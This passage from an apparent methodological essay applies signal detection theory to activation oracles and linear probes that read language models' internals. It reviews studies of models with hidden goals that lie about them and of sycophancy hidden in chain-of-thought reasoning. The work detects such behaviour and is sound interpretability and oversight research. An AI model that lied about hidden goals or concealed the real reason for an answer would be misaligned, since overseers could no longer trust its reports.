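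AUC also averages over all thresholds, including many that nobody would use. *Telling FIBS* (2026) tested an activation oracle on eight models that had hidden goals and lied about them. The oracle's scores separated lies from honest answers with AUCs between 0.80 and 1.00. But at a threshold that allowed 2% false alarms, it caught only 18 of one model's 282 lies (6%), compared with between 13% and 99% for the other seven models. For that one model, d′ at this threshold is 0.53, while an AUC of 0.80 or more corresponds to a d_a of at least 1.19. If the scores were normally distributed, this difference would require a z-ROC slope of about 1.5 or more, with scores for lies varying less than scores for honest answers. Cacioli found the reverse pattern. The AUC correctly described how the scores ranked the two kinds of answer, but someone who wanted an alarm with few false positives would have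 needed the hit rate at 2% false alarms.

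## Yes/no oracles that default to one answer

Two groups of researchers have tested whether activation oracles can detect sycophancy, a model's tendency to give users the answer they seem to want. The first group found almost no signal. The second replied that a signal existed but that the oracle's bias toward answering "No" had hidden it. A default answer can hide sensitivity in this way, but it is much less certain that this happened in the first group's experiment.

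### The sycophancy dispute

*Current activation oracles are hard to use* (Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda) draws on Scruples, a dataset of anecdotes by people who wonder whether they behaved badly. The target model, Qwen3-32B, had to answer A or B. A hint about the user's opinion reliably flipped its answer on about 200 prompts. The test used 10 prompts with a hint and 10 without. The model consistently answered A without the hint. With the hint, it consistently answered B and defended that answer in its chain of thought without mentioning the user's preference.

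The oracle read activations from the user's prompt, from every fifth token of the chain of thought, and from the tokens just before the response. The questions included "Is this answer influenced by the user?" and "Is the model biasing its answer?". Most positions gave little signal, but using activations from the whole assistant turn produced an AUC of 0.60. When the oracle predicted from the last tokens before the response whether the model would say A or B, the AUC was 0.55. The study's opening summary gives about 0.55 for sycophancy itself. Every hinted run ended in B and every other run in A, so both tasks split the runs identically. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the conference version, still concludes that the oracle cannot reliably distinguish the two kinds of reasoning.

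Bauer and colleagues call the near-chance result "largely a calibration artifact". On their own sycophancy task, where the oracle also reads activations from the chain of thought, the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50. When they ranked the same cases by the logit margin between "Yes" and "No", the AUC was 0.83.

Since AUC = Φ(d′/√2), an AUC of 0.83 gives a d′ of √2 × 0.954, or about 1.35. With its threshold at the midpoint, such an oracle would get Φ(1.35/2), or 75%, of a balanced test right. Accuracy on a balanced test is ½ + (H − F)/2, so an accuracy that rounds to 0.50 means that H and F differ by at most one percentage point. With a d′ of 1.35, the threshold must then be far from the midpoint, at a c of about 3 or more, and the oracle would answer "Yes" to no more than about one sycophantic response in a hundred. A c of 3 would maximise accuracy only if about one response in 58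 were sycophantic.

### Whether the default explains the first result

The two experiments differ in almost every respect that could matter.

| | Jakkli and colleagues | Bauer and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Target model | Qwen3-32B | apparently Qwen3-8B |
| Cases | 10 runs with a hint, 10 without | a task based on Scruples |
| Activations | several positions, up to the whole assistant turn | chain of thought, by default at least 20 tokens |
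| Score behind the AUC | not specified | Yes/No logit margin |
| AUC | about 0.55 to 0.60 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy | not reported | 0.50 |

How to interpret the first AUC depends on the score used to compute it. If Jakkli and colleagues ranked the runs by logit margin, their AUC already covers every threshold, and a default answer could not have lowered it. If they used the oracle's final answers, the ROC curve has only one point between its two corners. The area under it is then (1 + H − F)/2, which is the balanced accuracy, and a default answer lowers it just as it lowers accuracy. An oracle that said "Yes" to two of the ten hinted runs and to none of the others would score exactly 0.60. One would expect about this result with a d′ of 1.35 and a c of 1.5.

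The published values, 0.55 and 0.60, fit this possibility. With 10 runs of each kind, an AUC computed from final answers must be a multiple of 0.05, whereas one computed from ranked margins could be any multiple of 0.01. But two values are weak evidence, and an AUC is normally computed from graded scores. If these were too, a threshold error explains none of the difference between 0.60 and 0.83.

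Chance probably does not explain all of it either. By the usual variance formula, an AUC of 0.60 from 10 runs of each kind has a 95% interval of roughly 0.35 to 0.80. An oracle with a true AUC of 0.83 would score 0.60 or less once or twice in a hundred such tests. But the test was too small to distinguish a useless oracle from one with a true AUC of 0.75.

Oracles answer some questions better when they are given more activations. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why Qwen3-8B was about to revise its reasoning. Its answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 for correctness with the final token's activation and 2.10 with those of the last 50 tokens. Several of the positions that Jakkli and colleagues tried may therefore have supplied too few activations. But their 0.60 came from the whole assistant turn, so a short window cannot explain it.

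The two tasks may also define sycophancy differently. In *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks*, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues built another Scruples task for Qwen3-32B, in which the user states a preference in every run to be classified. They label a run sycophantic if, among other conditions, stating the preference raises the model's rate of agreement on that anecdote by more than 30 percentage points, and non-sycophantic if it raises the rate by less than 5 points. The model was less certain of its answer in the sycophantic runs, and a score based on this uncertainty alone reached an AUC of 0.83.

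If the task used by Bauer and colleagues has the same weakness, an oracle could do well on it by detecting uncertainty. The runs in the first experiment would contain less of this clue, because the model answered consistently both with and without the hint. They contained a different clue, because the hint always appeared with the letter B. A probe trained on those runs could learn to detect the letter, but nothing in a question about the user's influence would lead an oracle to connect B with influence. The probe that Jakkli and colleagues trained for comparison scored 0.77, but on its own training data, so the score is weak evidence of what an oracle should have achieved.

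Another possibility is that fewer of the runs contained a readable sign of sycophancy. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026), a theoretical paper on detecting bias in language models' activations, works out the AUC when only a share α of the cases in each class carries any evidence and the rest are neutral. With s as the distance between the means of the cases that do carry evidence, in standard deviations,

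AUC = α² Φ(s/√2) + 2α(1 − α) Φ(s/(2√2)) + (1 − α)²/2

The three terms cover pairs in which both cases, one case, or neither case carries evidence. With s = 1.35, the AUC is 0.83 if every case carries evidence, 0.67 if half do, and 0.61 if 30% do. The same oracle could therefore produce both published results without any change in its threshold or in how well it reads the evidence.

Bauer and colleagues showed that a default answer can hide a d′ of 1.35, but not that this happened in the earlier test. An experimenter could check this by running the oracles for both model sizes on both sets of prompts, with the same token windows, and ranking every run by its logit margin.

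### Measuring an oracle by its logit margin

For each case, the experimenter records the logit margin at the position where the oracle's answer begins. Log-probabilities give the same margin, because they differ from logits by a constant that is the same for both words and cancels out. A word can have several spellings, such as "Yes" and "yes", so *Sensitivity or Criterion?* uses the most probable spelling of each answer. It uses a model's margins only if their sign matches at least 99% of the answers the model gave. It also excludes cases with no answer word near the start of the output, which removed 959 of one model's 1,878 examples on one benchmark. A study should report such losses, because the missing cases may be the difficult ones.

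The oracle's stated confidence is a poor substitute for the margin. Torrielli, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles*, compared several confidence measures on four oracles that had to name a secret word. Scoring each candidate word by its log-probability separated right answers from wrong ones best on all four. The confidence that the oracles wrote down as a number gave no useful signal on any of them.

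The next step is to draw the ROC curve. Suppose an oracle produces these margins for ten responses:

| Response | Margins |
|---|---|
| Sycophantic | −0.8, −1.1, −1.9, −2.4, −3.0 |
| Not sycophantic | −1.6, −2.2, −2.9, −3.5, −4.1 |

Every margin is below zero, so the oracle answers "No" ten times and gets 50% right. (A model that always answers "Yes" has all its margins above zero and also gets 50%.) To draw the curve, the experimenter goes through the margins from highest to lowest, moving up by one fifth for each sycophantic response and right by one fifth for each of the others. The area under the curve is 0.76, which equals the fraction of pairs of one sycophantic and one other response in which the sycophantic response has the higher margin (19 of 25). With a threshold of −2.0, the oracle would have three hits, one false alarm and 70% accuracy.

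The experimenter must choose that threshold on data outside the test sample, or it will fit chance patterns in that sample. With 10 cases of each kind and uninformative margins, the best threshold for the sample gets 62% right on average, which could be mistaken for modest success. Ivanova and colleagues try 99 thresholds on a validation set, keep the one with the highest product of hit rate and correct-rejection rate, and use it unchanged on the test set. In their Scruples task, no anecdote appears in both the validation and test sets, so the threshold cannot benefit from familiar anecdotes.

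Choosing a threshold takes few labelled cases. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* corrected language models' thresholds on several benchmarks using fifty labelled examples from each. On 19 of 20 model-benchmark combinations, adding a constant to the score of one answer word, which is the same as moving the threshold, worked as well as adding a vector to the activations.

A report on the oracle should then give the AUC with its interval, and the hit rate, false-alarm rate and accuracy at two thresholds, zero and the chosen one. The AUC measures how well the margins rank the cases. The accuracy at zero is what a user gets from reading the oracle's answers, and the accuracy at the chosen threshold is what a user could get with a few dozen labelled cases. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) exposes a default in another way. It computes accuracy separately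 for questions whose right answer is "Yes" and questions whose right answer is "No", and reports the lower of the two, so an oracle that always answers "No" scores zero. It also finds that some language models lean strongly towards "Yes" and others towards "No", so an experimenter should not assume that an oracle built on another model shares the Qwen oracles' default.

The choice of measure also affects benchmark totals. Bauer and colleagues recommend AUC as the default for the yes/no tasks in AObench, which consists of eleven evaluations. The chance-adjusted total they report rises from 0.244 for the original training recipe to 0.435 for their improved one. The usual adjustment is (score − chance)/(1 − chance), which gives 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect score. Under that formula, the original oracle would get 0 on the sycophancy task if the benchmark used accuracy and 0.66 if it used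 AUC. If all eleven evaluations count equally, this one choice changes the total by 0.06, twice the gain they obtained by replacing web text in the training data with reasoning from the target model.

### Several questions in one ROC curve

Bauer and colleagues found that AUC depends much less on the wording of a question than accuracy does. One would expect this if changing the wording adds roughly the same amount to every margin, because such an offset leaves the ranking of cases unchanged as long as every case comes with the same question. But if an experimenter pools the margins from different questions into one ROC curve, the offsets affect the ranking.

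Suppose an oracle has a d′ of 1.35 on each of two questions, which gives an AUC of 0.83 for each, but its margins on the second question are all three standard deviations higher. With equal numbers of present and absent cases for both questions, the pooled AUC is only 0.70, because absent cases from the second question often outrank present cases from the first. No user would need to make that comparison.

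Pooling can also make an oracle look sensitive when it isn't. Suppose d′ is zero on both questions, with the same offset between them, and the property is present in 20% of cases for the first question and 80% for the second. The pooled AUC is 0.79 because the ranking reflects which question was asked, even though the oracle's scores don't separate present cases from absent ones on either question.

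Computing the AUC within each question and then averaging avoids both errors, as does counting only pairs of cases that share a question. Subtracting each question's average margin before pooling is safe only when every question has the same share of present cases, because otherwise the subtraction also removes part of the real difference. Balancing the classes within each question from the start prevents only the second error.

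An oracle's response bias probably often differs between questions. In the missing-information test described earlier, an oracle for Qwen3-32B answered "missing information" in 59% of the cases where nothing was missing. Its default on that question was the opposite of the "No" that Bauer and colleagues describe.

### What one answer from a biased oracle is worth

Many users will ask an oracle about a single response and have no test set. The next table shows what they can conclude from its answer when d′ is 1.35 and the property has a prior probability of 50%.

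| c | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Chance of presence after "Yes" | Chance of presence after "No" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 75% | 25% | 75% | 25% |
| 1 | 37% | 4.7% | 89% | 40% |
| 2 | 9% | 0.4% | 96% | 48% |
| 3 | 1% | 0.01% | 99% | 50% |

The more strongly an oracle defaults to "No", the less informative its "No" becomes and the more informative its "Yes" becomes. The 99% in the last row should not be taken literally, because it depends on the far tail of a normal distribution. Confirming a false-alarm rate of 0.01% would take tens of thousands of absent cases, and a "Yes" caused by an unrelated quirk of the oracle would invalidate the figure.

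*Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) applies this logic to an oracle asked which answer a model had already settled on, "drive" or "walk". The researchers first gave the oracle activations from eight unrelated prompts, on subjects such as philosophy and recipes. It answered "drive" in 19 of 23 usable cases, so they treat "walk" as informative and "drive" as weak evidence.

The study's baseline is easy for any user to copy, but it has limits. With 4 "walk" answers in 23, the true rate could be from about 7% to 37%, and the interval would be wider if it accounted for each prompt supplying about three of the cases. The false-alarm rate for "walk" should also come from runs in which the model had settled on "drive", not from unrelated prompts, but the study had only six readouts from such runs at the relevant point.

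A user who can see the logits can learn more from a single question. A margin of −2 between the "Yes" and "No" logits means little by itself, but the user can ask the oracle the same question about activations from, say, fifty similar responses known not to be sycophantic. If the new response has a higher margin than 48 of those fifty, that is evidence of sycophancy even though the oracle answered "No" every time.

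### A cautious threshold or a preference for "No"

An oracle that rarely answers "Yes" to "Is this answer influenced by the user?" may need strong evidence before it reports influence, or it may favour the word "No". Both raise the criterion c, and one wording of the question cannot distinguish them. Asking the question in reverse as well, so that "No" means influence is present, separates the two. Averaging over the order of two answer options, as in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, does not, because it removes only a preference for a position.

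*Sensitivity or Criterion?* uses this method on language models that decide whether to act. Its test, FLIPACT, has 1,880 main questions about everyday physical situations, such as whether using a humidifier is a wise choice in a very dry room. A fixed rule gives each question an evidence score, which measures how much closer the tool would bring the situation to normal. The score is |v| − |v + m|, where v is the current state's signed distance from normal and m is the change the tool makes. A humidifier that adds two steps of moisture to a room two steps too dry scores +2, and a dehumidifier that removes three steps in the same room scores −3. The right answer is "Yes" whenever the score is above zero.

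The researchers then fit a curve to each model's answers:

P(act) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(score − τ)))

The slope a measures sensitivity, and τ is the score at which the model is equally likely to say "act" or "don't act". A positive τ means the model is biased toward "don't act". On this test, τ is close to a linear function of c/d′, so it resembles the criterion but also depends on sensitivity.

Three reversed wordings, such as "Is using the tool a mistake?", make "No" the answer in favour of acting. A real reluctance to act should raise τ under both kinds of wording. A preference for the word "No" should raise it under the usual wording and lower it under the reversed ones. If τ_d is the threshold on the evidence and b the preference for "No", then

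τ_usual = τ_d + b

τ_reversed = τ_d − b

Adding the two equations and halving gives τ_d, and subtracting and halving gives b. For Qwen3.5-27B, τ is 3.07 under the usual wording and averages −3.41 under the reversed ones, so τ_d = (3.07 − 3.41)/2 = −0.17 and b = (3.07 + 3.41)/2 = 3.24. Its apparent caution is almost entirely a bias toward answering "No". For gemma-3-27b, the values are 2.45 and 4.39, so τ_d = 3.42 and b = −0.97. This model does tend not to act, and its slight bias toward "Yes" makes that tendency look weaker than it is under the usual wording.

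The study applied the method to 16 models. The table shows eight of them, and the reversed values were calculated from the published τ_d and b.

| Model | τ, usual wording | τ, reversed wordings | τ_d | b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 3.57 | −4.41 | −0.42 | 3.99 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 3.37 | −2.72 | 0.32 | 3.04 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 3.07 | −3.41 | −0.17 | 3.24 |
| GLM-4-32B | 2.56 | −4.28 | −0.86 | 3.42 |
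| Qwen3-8B | 2.34 | −0.44 | 0.95 | 1.39 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.05 | 0.22 | 0.63 | 0.41 |
| phi-4 | 1.45 | 2.93 | 2.19 | −0.74 |
| gemma-3-27b | 2.45 | 4.39 | 3.42 | −0.97 |

The scores run from −3 to 3, so values of τ outside that range are extrapolations, and only their sign is reliable. The four models with a large b, the three Qwen3.5 models and GLM-4-32B, answered "Yes" to 15–20% of the questions in the usual wording and mostly to 9–26% in the reversed wordings. The other twelve models remain reluctant to act after the correction. As a check, the researchers applied the method to a model that returns a probability instead of an answer word, and b was −0.20 ± 0.24, consistent with zero.

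Ordinary paraphrases would not have revealed the preference. Under five rewordings in which "Yes" still meant acting, τ stayed positive for at least 15 of the 16 models, including at least two of the three Qwen3.5 models. A default answer that persists across paraphrases may therefore still reflect a preference for a particular word.

These results concern models' decisions about tools, so we can't infer an oracle's b from them. But the table does include the models behind the disputed oracles. Qwen3-8B has a larger preference for "No" than Qwen3-32B, whose preference is small, although the curves for Qwen3-8B's reversed wordings fitted badly. If oracles inherit such preferences, a "No" default would be a better explanation for what Bauer and colleagues saw than for the earlier result on the 32B model.

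The method needs little change for oracles. They give no graded evidence score, so the experimenter uses c in place of τ. Suppose the oracle answers "Yes" to "Is this answer influenced by the user?" for 30% of the sycophantic responses and 3% of the others, so that d′ is about 1.35 and c is 1.20. The experimenter then asks, about the same activations, "Is this answer free of the user's influence?", and counts "No" as a report of sycophancy. If the oracle answers "No" for 93% of the sycophantic responses and 55% of the others, d′ is again 1.35, but c is −0.80. The threshold on the evidence is (1.20 − 0.80)/2 = 0.20, and the preference for "No" is (1.20 + 0.80)/2 = 1.00.

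The two values of d′ need to be compared before the calculation, because an oracle may understand a reversed question less well than the original. A large drop in d′ means the oracle is not treating the two questions as opposites, so the calculation would mix a failure to understand the question with a preference for "yes" or "no".

With logit margins, the experimenter can remove the preference from each case separately. If the evidence for sycophancy adds e to the first margin and subtracts e from the second, while a preference for one word adds w to both, then half the difference between the margins is e. Ranking responses by this difference also keeps w out of the pooled ROC curve when w varies between questions.

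If the oracle's preference for "No" is the same across questions, adding one constant to the score of "Yes" removes it everywhere. A threshold on the evidence may differ between questions, such as those about sycophancy and missing information, in which case each question needs its own labelled cases to correct for it.

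## When a probe finds what the model's answer does not show

A model's own answers can have the same defects as an oracle's, such as a badly placed threshold or a bias toward one word. The common claim that language models "know more than they say" usually rests on a probe that detects some property more reliably than the model does when asked directly. If a researcher scores the probe by AUC and the model by accuracy, part of the gap may come from such response bias.

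### A model that always answers YES

Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, gave 1,200 logic problems to Qwen3-0.6B. Each prompt listed premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked for one word, YES or NO, on whether the conclusion followed. The conclusion followed in 600 trials. In the other 600, a single edit, usually a negation, had made it invalid. The model answered YES every time, so it got exactly 50% right.

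A linear probe on the model's layer-18 activations separated the valid conclusions from the altered ones with an AUC of 0.964. The problems came from 30 proof structures, each written out in 20 subject areas, and Villuri and colleagues always tested the probe on a structure that was not in its training data. Ranking the trials by the model's logit margin, which requires no training or labels, gave an AUC of 0.887. The margins were clearly lower for the altered conclusions, but all 1,200 were above zero, with a mean 4.6 standard deviations above it, so the model never answered NO.

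The researchers then fitted a new threshold on 29 structures at a time and applied it to the thirtieth. It came out at about 2.93 instead of zero, and accuracy rose from 50.0% to 81.0%. Signal detection theory predicts this figure from the AUC alone:

d′ = √2 · z(0.887) = √2 × 1.21 = 1.71

best accuracy = Φ(1.71/2) = 80%

Measuring the distance between the two sets of margins directly gave a d′ of 1.72. The same calculation for the probe gave a d′ of 2.54 and a best accuracy of 90%, and the probe's actual accuracy was 89.8%.

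No one could have found any of this from the model's answers alone. The hit rate and the false-alarm rate are both 1, so after the log-linear correction d′ is zero and c is −3.1, a value that reflects only the number of trials. Calculated from the margins, c is about −6. This calculation converts the published offset, which apparently uses the standard deviation of all margins together, to units of the standard deviation within one class.

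The bias also seems to be a preference for the word YES, not a low standard of proof. When Villuri and colleagues negated the question, so that NO became the right answer for a valid conclusion, the model still rarely answered NO. It did so 40 times, and 32 of those were on altered conclusions, where NO was now wrong.

Adding four worked examples to the prompt had almost the same effect as fitting the threshold. The examples moved the mean margin from 4.64 standard deviations above zero to 0.01 and raised accuracy to 81.9%, while the AUC hardly changed (0.880 before, 0.893 after). Letting the model reason in writing before it answered raised accuracy to 90.2%. No threshold on the original margins could have reached that accuracy, so the reasoning probably improved the evidence.

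The researchers varied the wording, the answer words and their order across five models to see how general the pattern was. In the 90 combinations whose answer words had a natural meaning, accuracy fell as the offset grew (rank correlation −0.93). Within each model, the margin's AUC varied two to eight times less than accuracy.

### Miscalibrated, concealed or absent

A logit margin has the same mathematical form as a probe's score. If the model may choose only between YES and NO, its answer depends on the sign of

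m = u · h

where h is the activation at the last position after the final layer, and u is the difference between the model's output weights for the two words. The answer is thus the decision of a linear probe whose direction u comes from the model's training and whose threshold is zero. Information about validity can get lost because u points the wrong way, or because zero lies outside the range of the margins. It cannot reappear later, since m depends only on h, and the answer depends only on m.

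Villuri and colleagues use this to distinguish three reasons why a model's answers may be at chance. An experimenter can apply it as a procedure:

1. Rank the cases by logit margin. If the AUC is high, the model is miscalibrated, and a new threshold or a few worked examples should repair its answers.
2. If the margin's AUC is near 0.5, train a probe and test it on held-out groups. If the probe's AUC is high, the information is concealed. Moving the threshold will not help, and only someone with access to the activations can recover it.
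3. If the probe's AUC is also near 0.5, the information is absent, at least in any form that a linear probe can find.

They built a maze task to test whether the procedure would report absence when it should. The prompt describes an ant's moves on a grid, such as "move 3 units left", and the candidate answer states where the ant ends up. Each false position is the true endpoint of another path, so the candidate alone does not reveal whether it is correct, and a probe given only the candidate scored exactly 0.500. Qwen3-0.6B again answered YES on every trial. The table compares the tasks and gives the best accuracy that each margin AUC implies under the standard assumptions.

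| Model and task | Answers correct | Margin AUC | Best accuracy implied | Accuracy with fitted threshold | Probe AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, logic | 50.0% | 0.887 | 80% | 81.0% | 0.964 |
| 4B, logic | 92.3% | 0.979 | 92% | 92.7% | 0.989 |
| 8B, logic | 94.3% | 0.980 | 93% | 94.2% | 0.989 |
| 1.7B, maze | 52.5% | 0.799 | 72% | 70.9% | not reported |
| 0.6B, maze, 2–3 moves | all YES | 0.587 | 56% | not reported | 0.704 |
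| 0.6B, maze, 4–6 moves | all YES | 0.538 | 53% | not reported | 0.581 |

On the longer paths, neither the margin nor the probe detects much. This is the case of absence, which here can include a weak signal. With 1,600 trials, a probe AUC of 0.581 is several standard errors above 0.5 if the trials are independent, but it corresponds to a d′ of only 0.29.

The shorter paths are harder to classify. The margin's d′ is 0.31 and the probe's is 0.76, so more than half of the probe's sensitivity is missing from the margin. This is mostly concealment, and no threshold would raise the answers' accuracy much above 56%. On the logic task, by contrast, the margin's d′ is two thirds of the probe's at 0.6B, and the AUC gap shrinks to about 0.01 in the larger models. The paper concludes that most "hidden knowledge" is already present in the output logits. That describes the logic task well, but the maze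 results show that it need not hold for other tasks.

The three categories also leave out the simpler failure of not answering YES or NO. The table gives forced-choice results, but when the 8B model could write freely, 113 of its 1,200 responses contained neither word, and its accuracy fell to 84.8%.

### Answers that rank the cases in reverse

All three diagnoses assume that the margin's AUC is at least 0.5, but it can be much lower. In 30 further prompts, Villuri and colleagues replaced YES and NO with arbitrary letters, B for a valid conclusion and A for an invalid one. In one version, the 4B model's margin had an AUC of 0.03, or a d′ of about −2.7. The margin separated valid from invalid conclusions almost perfectly, but in the wrong direction. Fitting a threshold left accuracy at about 50%, whereas swapping the letters would have given an AUC of 0.97.

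A shifted threshold cannot have this effect on its own, because moving the threshold is equivalent to adding the same constant to every margin. If a valid conclusion has a margin of 3.4 and an altered one has 2.9, subtracting 5 from both still leaves the valid one ahead by 0.5. The order of every pair stays the same, and so does the AUC.

A hit rate below the false-alarm rate is weaker evidence of a reversed ranking than an AUC below 0.5. If the two evidence distributions have unequal variances, the false-alarm rate can exceed the hit rate at some thresholds even when the AUC is above 0.5. With the z-ROC z(H) = 0.3 + 0.6 · z(F), for example, the AUC is 0.60, but at a false-alarm rate of 90% the hit rate is only 86%. People can also score below chance because they make mistakes in responding. *Referral Decision Making of General Practitioners* reports a negative d′ for two of 216 doctors and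 suggests that they may have mixed up "yes" and "no".

Laubrock's models often scored human texts as more likely to be AI-written than AI texts, even with ordinary answer words. The models were six open-weight base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters and their post-trained versions, which the developers had trained further as assistants. The score was the log-probability of "AI" minus the log-probability of "human", averaged over both orders of the two options. In the table, a positive d′ means that AI texts scored higher than human texts. Both columns of answers come from the same prompt.

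| Texts | Probes, median d′ | Base models' answers, d′ | Post-trained models' answers, d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 chat messages | 1.35 | −0.68 to −0.05 | −0.81 to 0.28 |
| 103 newspaper segments | 2.66 | −0.36 to 0.60 | −1.01 to 0.07 |
| 238 textbook summaries | 3.70 | −0.12 to 1.64 | −0.49 to 0.68 |

The lowest value for the chats, −0.81, corresponds to an AUC of 0.28, which is too far below 0.5 to be chance with 300 messages. Accuracy would not have revealed this reversed ranking, because in 23 of the 36 combinations of model and texts, the model gave the same answer to more than 95% of the texts, so its accuracy mostly reflected the class frequencies. An analyst who saw only those answers would have diagnosed a bad threshold, but correcting the threshold would have made the answers worse, because they would then have followed the reversed ranking.

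A reversed ranking does not prove that a model recognises AI text and reports the opposite, because the features that mark AI writing in one collection may mark human writing in another. Laubrock trained probes on the newspaper segments and applied them unchanged to the chats, where they also ranked the texts in reverse, with a median d′ of −0.46 in the two Gemma 3 models. Most of the post-trained models treated long words, nouns and adjectives as signs of AI, but in these chats the students' messages used more long words and the AI messages more verbs. A model that applied one fixed stereotype everywhere would therefore rank some collections in reverse.

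### Post-training can lower or raise sensitivity

Post-training made the authorship judgments worse on average. On identical prompts, d′ fell by an average of 0.34 across the six model families (95% interval 0.11 to 0.56), and it fell in 14 of 18 comparisons. With two rewordings of the prompt, the average drop was still 0.29. But d′ fell with all three wordings in only 8 of the 18 comparisons, so the result is weak evidence about any particular model.

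This is a change in sensitivity, and post-training does not necessarily affect the threshold in the same way. In the logic task, the base version of Qwen3-0.6B already had margins 2.6 standard deviations above zero, so Villuri and colleagues rule out post-training as the source of the model's preference for YES.

The base rates that Laubrock stated in the prompt were meant to move only the criterion. When the stated share of AI texts rises from 20% to 80%, the log-odds of "AI" should, by Bayes' rule, rise by the same amount for every text:

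ln(0.8/0.2) − ln(0.2/0.8) = ln 16 = 2.77

The base models shifted by only 0.18 to 1.40. Five of the six post-trained models shifted by 3.67 to 10.93, and the sixth by 1.21. The post-trained Gemma 3 4B shifted by 10.65, but by only 5.61 when the sentence named the share of human texts first. Post-trained models also give more extreme log-odds, and relative to that wider spread, their response to the base rate was still larger than the base models' in most but not all cases. Sensitivity changed by 0.14 on average, in no consistent direction, so the stated share mainly affected the criterion.

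Negated statements, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China", gave the opposite result. Probes distinguished true negated statements from false ones at or near the measurable maximum, a d′ of 4.54. But two of the base models almost always answered "False", and the d′ of their answers was 0.80 for OLMo 2 and −0.88 for Apertus 1.5. After supervised fine-tuning, the post-training stage in which a model learns to imitate example answers, these values rose to 3.36 and 4.54. Base models that already judged negated statements perfectly could not improve, and one of them, OLMo 3, dropped from 4.54 to 3.80.

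Apertus had both a strong bias and a reversed ranking. Laubrock applied a probe trained on simple statements to the negated ones, and the probe also ranked them in reverse, with a d′ of −1.43. The probe apparently detected whether the city and the country belonged together, regardless of the "not". The base model's answers may have relied on the same signal, although the study did not check this statement by statement.

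### What the labels contribute

A probe learns from hundreds or thousands of labelled examples, whereas the model usually has only the question. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, pointed out early that this makes the comparison unequal. They fine-tuned GPT2-XL on correct question-answer pairs and compared its answers with those of a probe on the original model. The fine-tuned model was 6.9 and 4.0 percentage points more accurate on two of the three datasets, and the probe was 1.7 points more accurate on the third. They also found that much of the probes' advantage over the original models came from better calibration on uncertain cases. On two of the three datasets, there were few cases where the probe was confident in the right answer and the model was confident in the wrong one.

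The objection hardly affects the main result for the logic task. The margin's AUC of 0.887 requires no labelled training, and the threshold can also be set without labels. Answering YES to the half of the trials with the highest margins also gave 81.0%, although this requires knowing that half of the conclusions are valid. Only the increase from 0.887 to the probe's 0.964 depends on labelled training.

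The objection is much more serious for the authorship judgments, because the probe learns from the labels which features mark AI writing in that collection. A classifier that counted words, trained on the same labels without activations, reached a d′ of 1.73 on the chats, compared with 1.35 for the probes. The probes' success may therefore not show that the model itself had identified who wrote the messages.

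Laubrock also put sixteen labelled examples in the prompt, which reliably raised d′ in 8 of 11 model conditions on the chats and in 4 of 6 on the textbook summaries. These examples improved the ranking, presumably by showing which features went with which answer, whereas worked examples in the logic task had mostly moved the threshold. They did not close the gap between base and post-trained models, so missing labels cannot explain all of it.

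In a larger experiment, Laubrock fine-tuned OLMo 2 on 20,000 ordinary conversations plus 1,994 authorship judgments of news articles. With correct labels on those judgments, the d′ of the model's answers reached 2.18 on the newspaper segments and 1.39 on the textbook summaries, compared with −0.06 and 0.03 with random labels. On the chats, the correct labels lowered the answers' d′ to −0.58, while probes trained on chats still reached 1.32. Fine-tuning on the correct labels had made the model answer from cues that work for news, and the probe trained on news makes the same mistake on chats. The gap between probe and answer therefore depends heavily on which of the two was trained with labels, and on what kind of text.

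In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) took more care over what a probe could learn from its labels. They tested whether models contain facts that they fail to express. They paired correct and incorrect answers to the same question and measured the share of pairs in which the correct answer scored higher. This measure resembles an AUC within each question, so a default answer cannot lower it. They compared a probe with scores computed from the model's output, including the probability of "True" when they asked the model whether an answer was correct.

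The probe was trained on separate questions, mostly ones the model already answered correctly, so that it could learn how activations differ between right and wrong answers without learning the answers to the test questions. It still ranked answers better than every output score in all three models. Its relative advantage averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of about 1,700 questions, the probe ranked the correct answer first even though the model had not produced it in 1,000 attempts.

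This is better evidence of concealed information than the logic task, because neither a shifted threshold nor facts supplied by the labels can explain it. But the probe, unlike the output scores, was trained to judge correctness. The measure also counts a tie as a failure, whereas an AUC would count it as half a success, so ties can exaggerate the probe's lead over a saturated output score. In the paper's example question, about which company makes the Volvo B58 bus, the model gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same probability of being correct, 0.980.

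### When the answer's own text gives it away

Many of the earlier claims come from experiments in which a model writes a free-form answer and a probe predicts whether the answer is correct. Villuri and colleagues repeated this with models that had to write out the conclusion of a proof. A classifier using ten features of the visible answer, such as its length, format and completeness, predicted correctness at least as well as the probe. When answers were graded by keyword matching, the classifier's AUC on new material was 0.870, against 0.856 for the probe. When two stronger language models graded the answers, the classifier's AUC reached 0.947 with the 4B model, against 0.818 for the probe.

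The result arose because these models mostly failed visibly, by writing fragments and half-finished conclusions. The keyword labels also depended partly on the wording of the answer, so any activation that reflected the wording could predict them. By those labels, 15.7% of answers were correct, compared with only 5.5% according to the stricter judges. The activations may still have contained information about correctness, but an experimenter would have to show that a probe adds information a reader couldn't get from the text.

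Even a probe that reads the activations before the model writes anything may be detecting only that a question is hard. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this by predicting one model's correctness from another model's activations for the same question. Across whole test sets, these probes did about as well as probes on the model's own activations. This could be because both models were right or both were wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. On the questions where they differed, probes on the model's own activations did about 5% better for facts and no better for mathematics.

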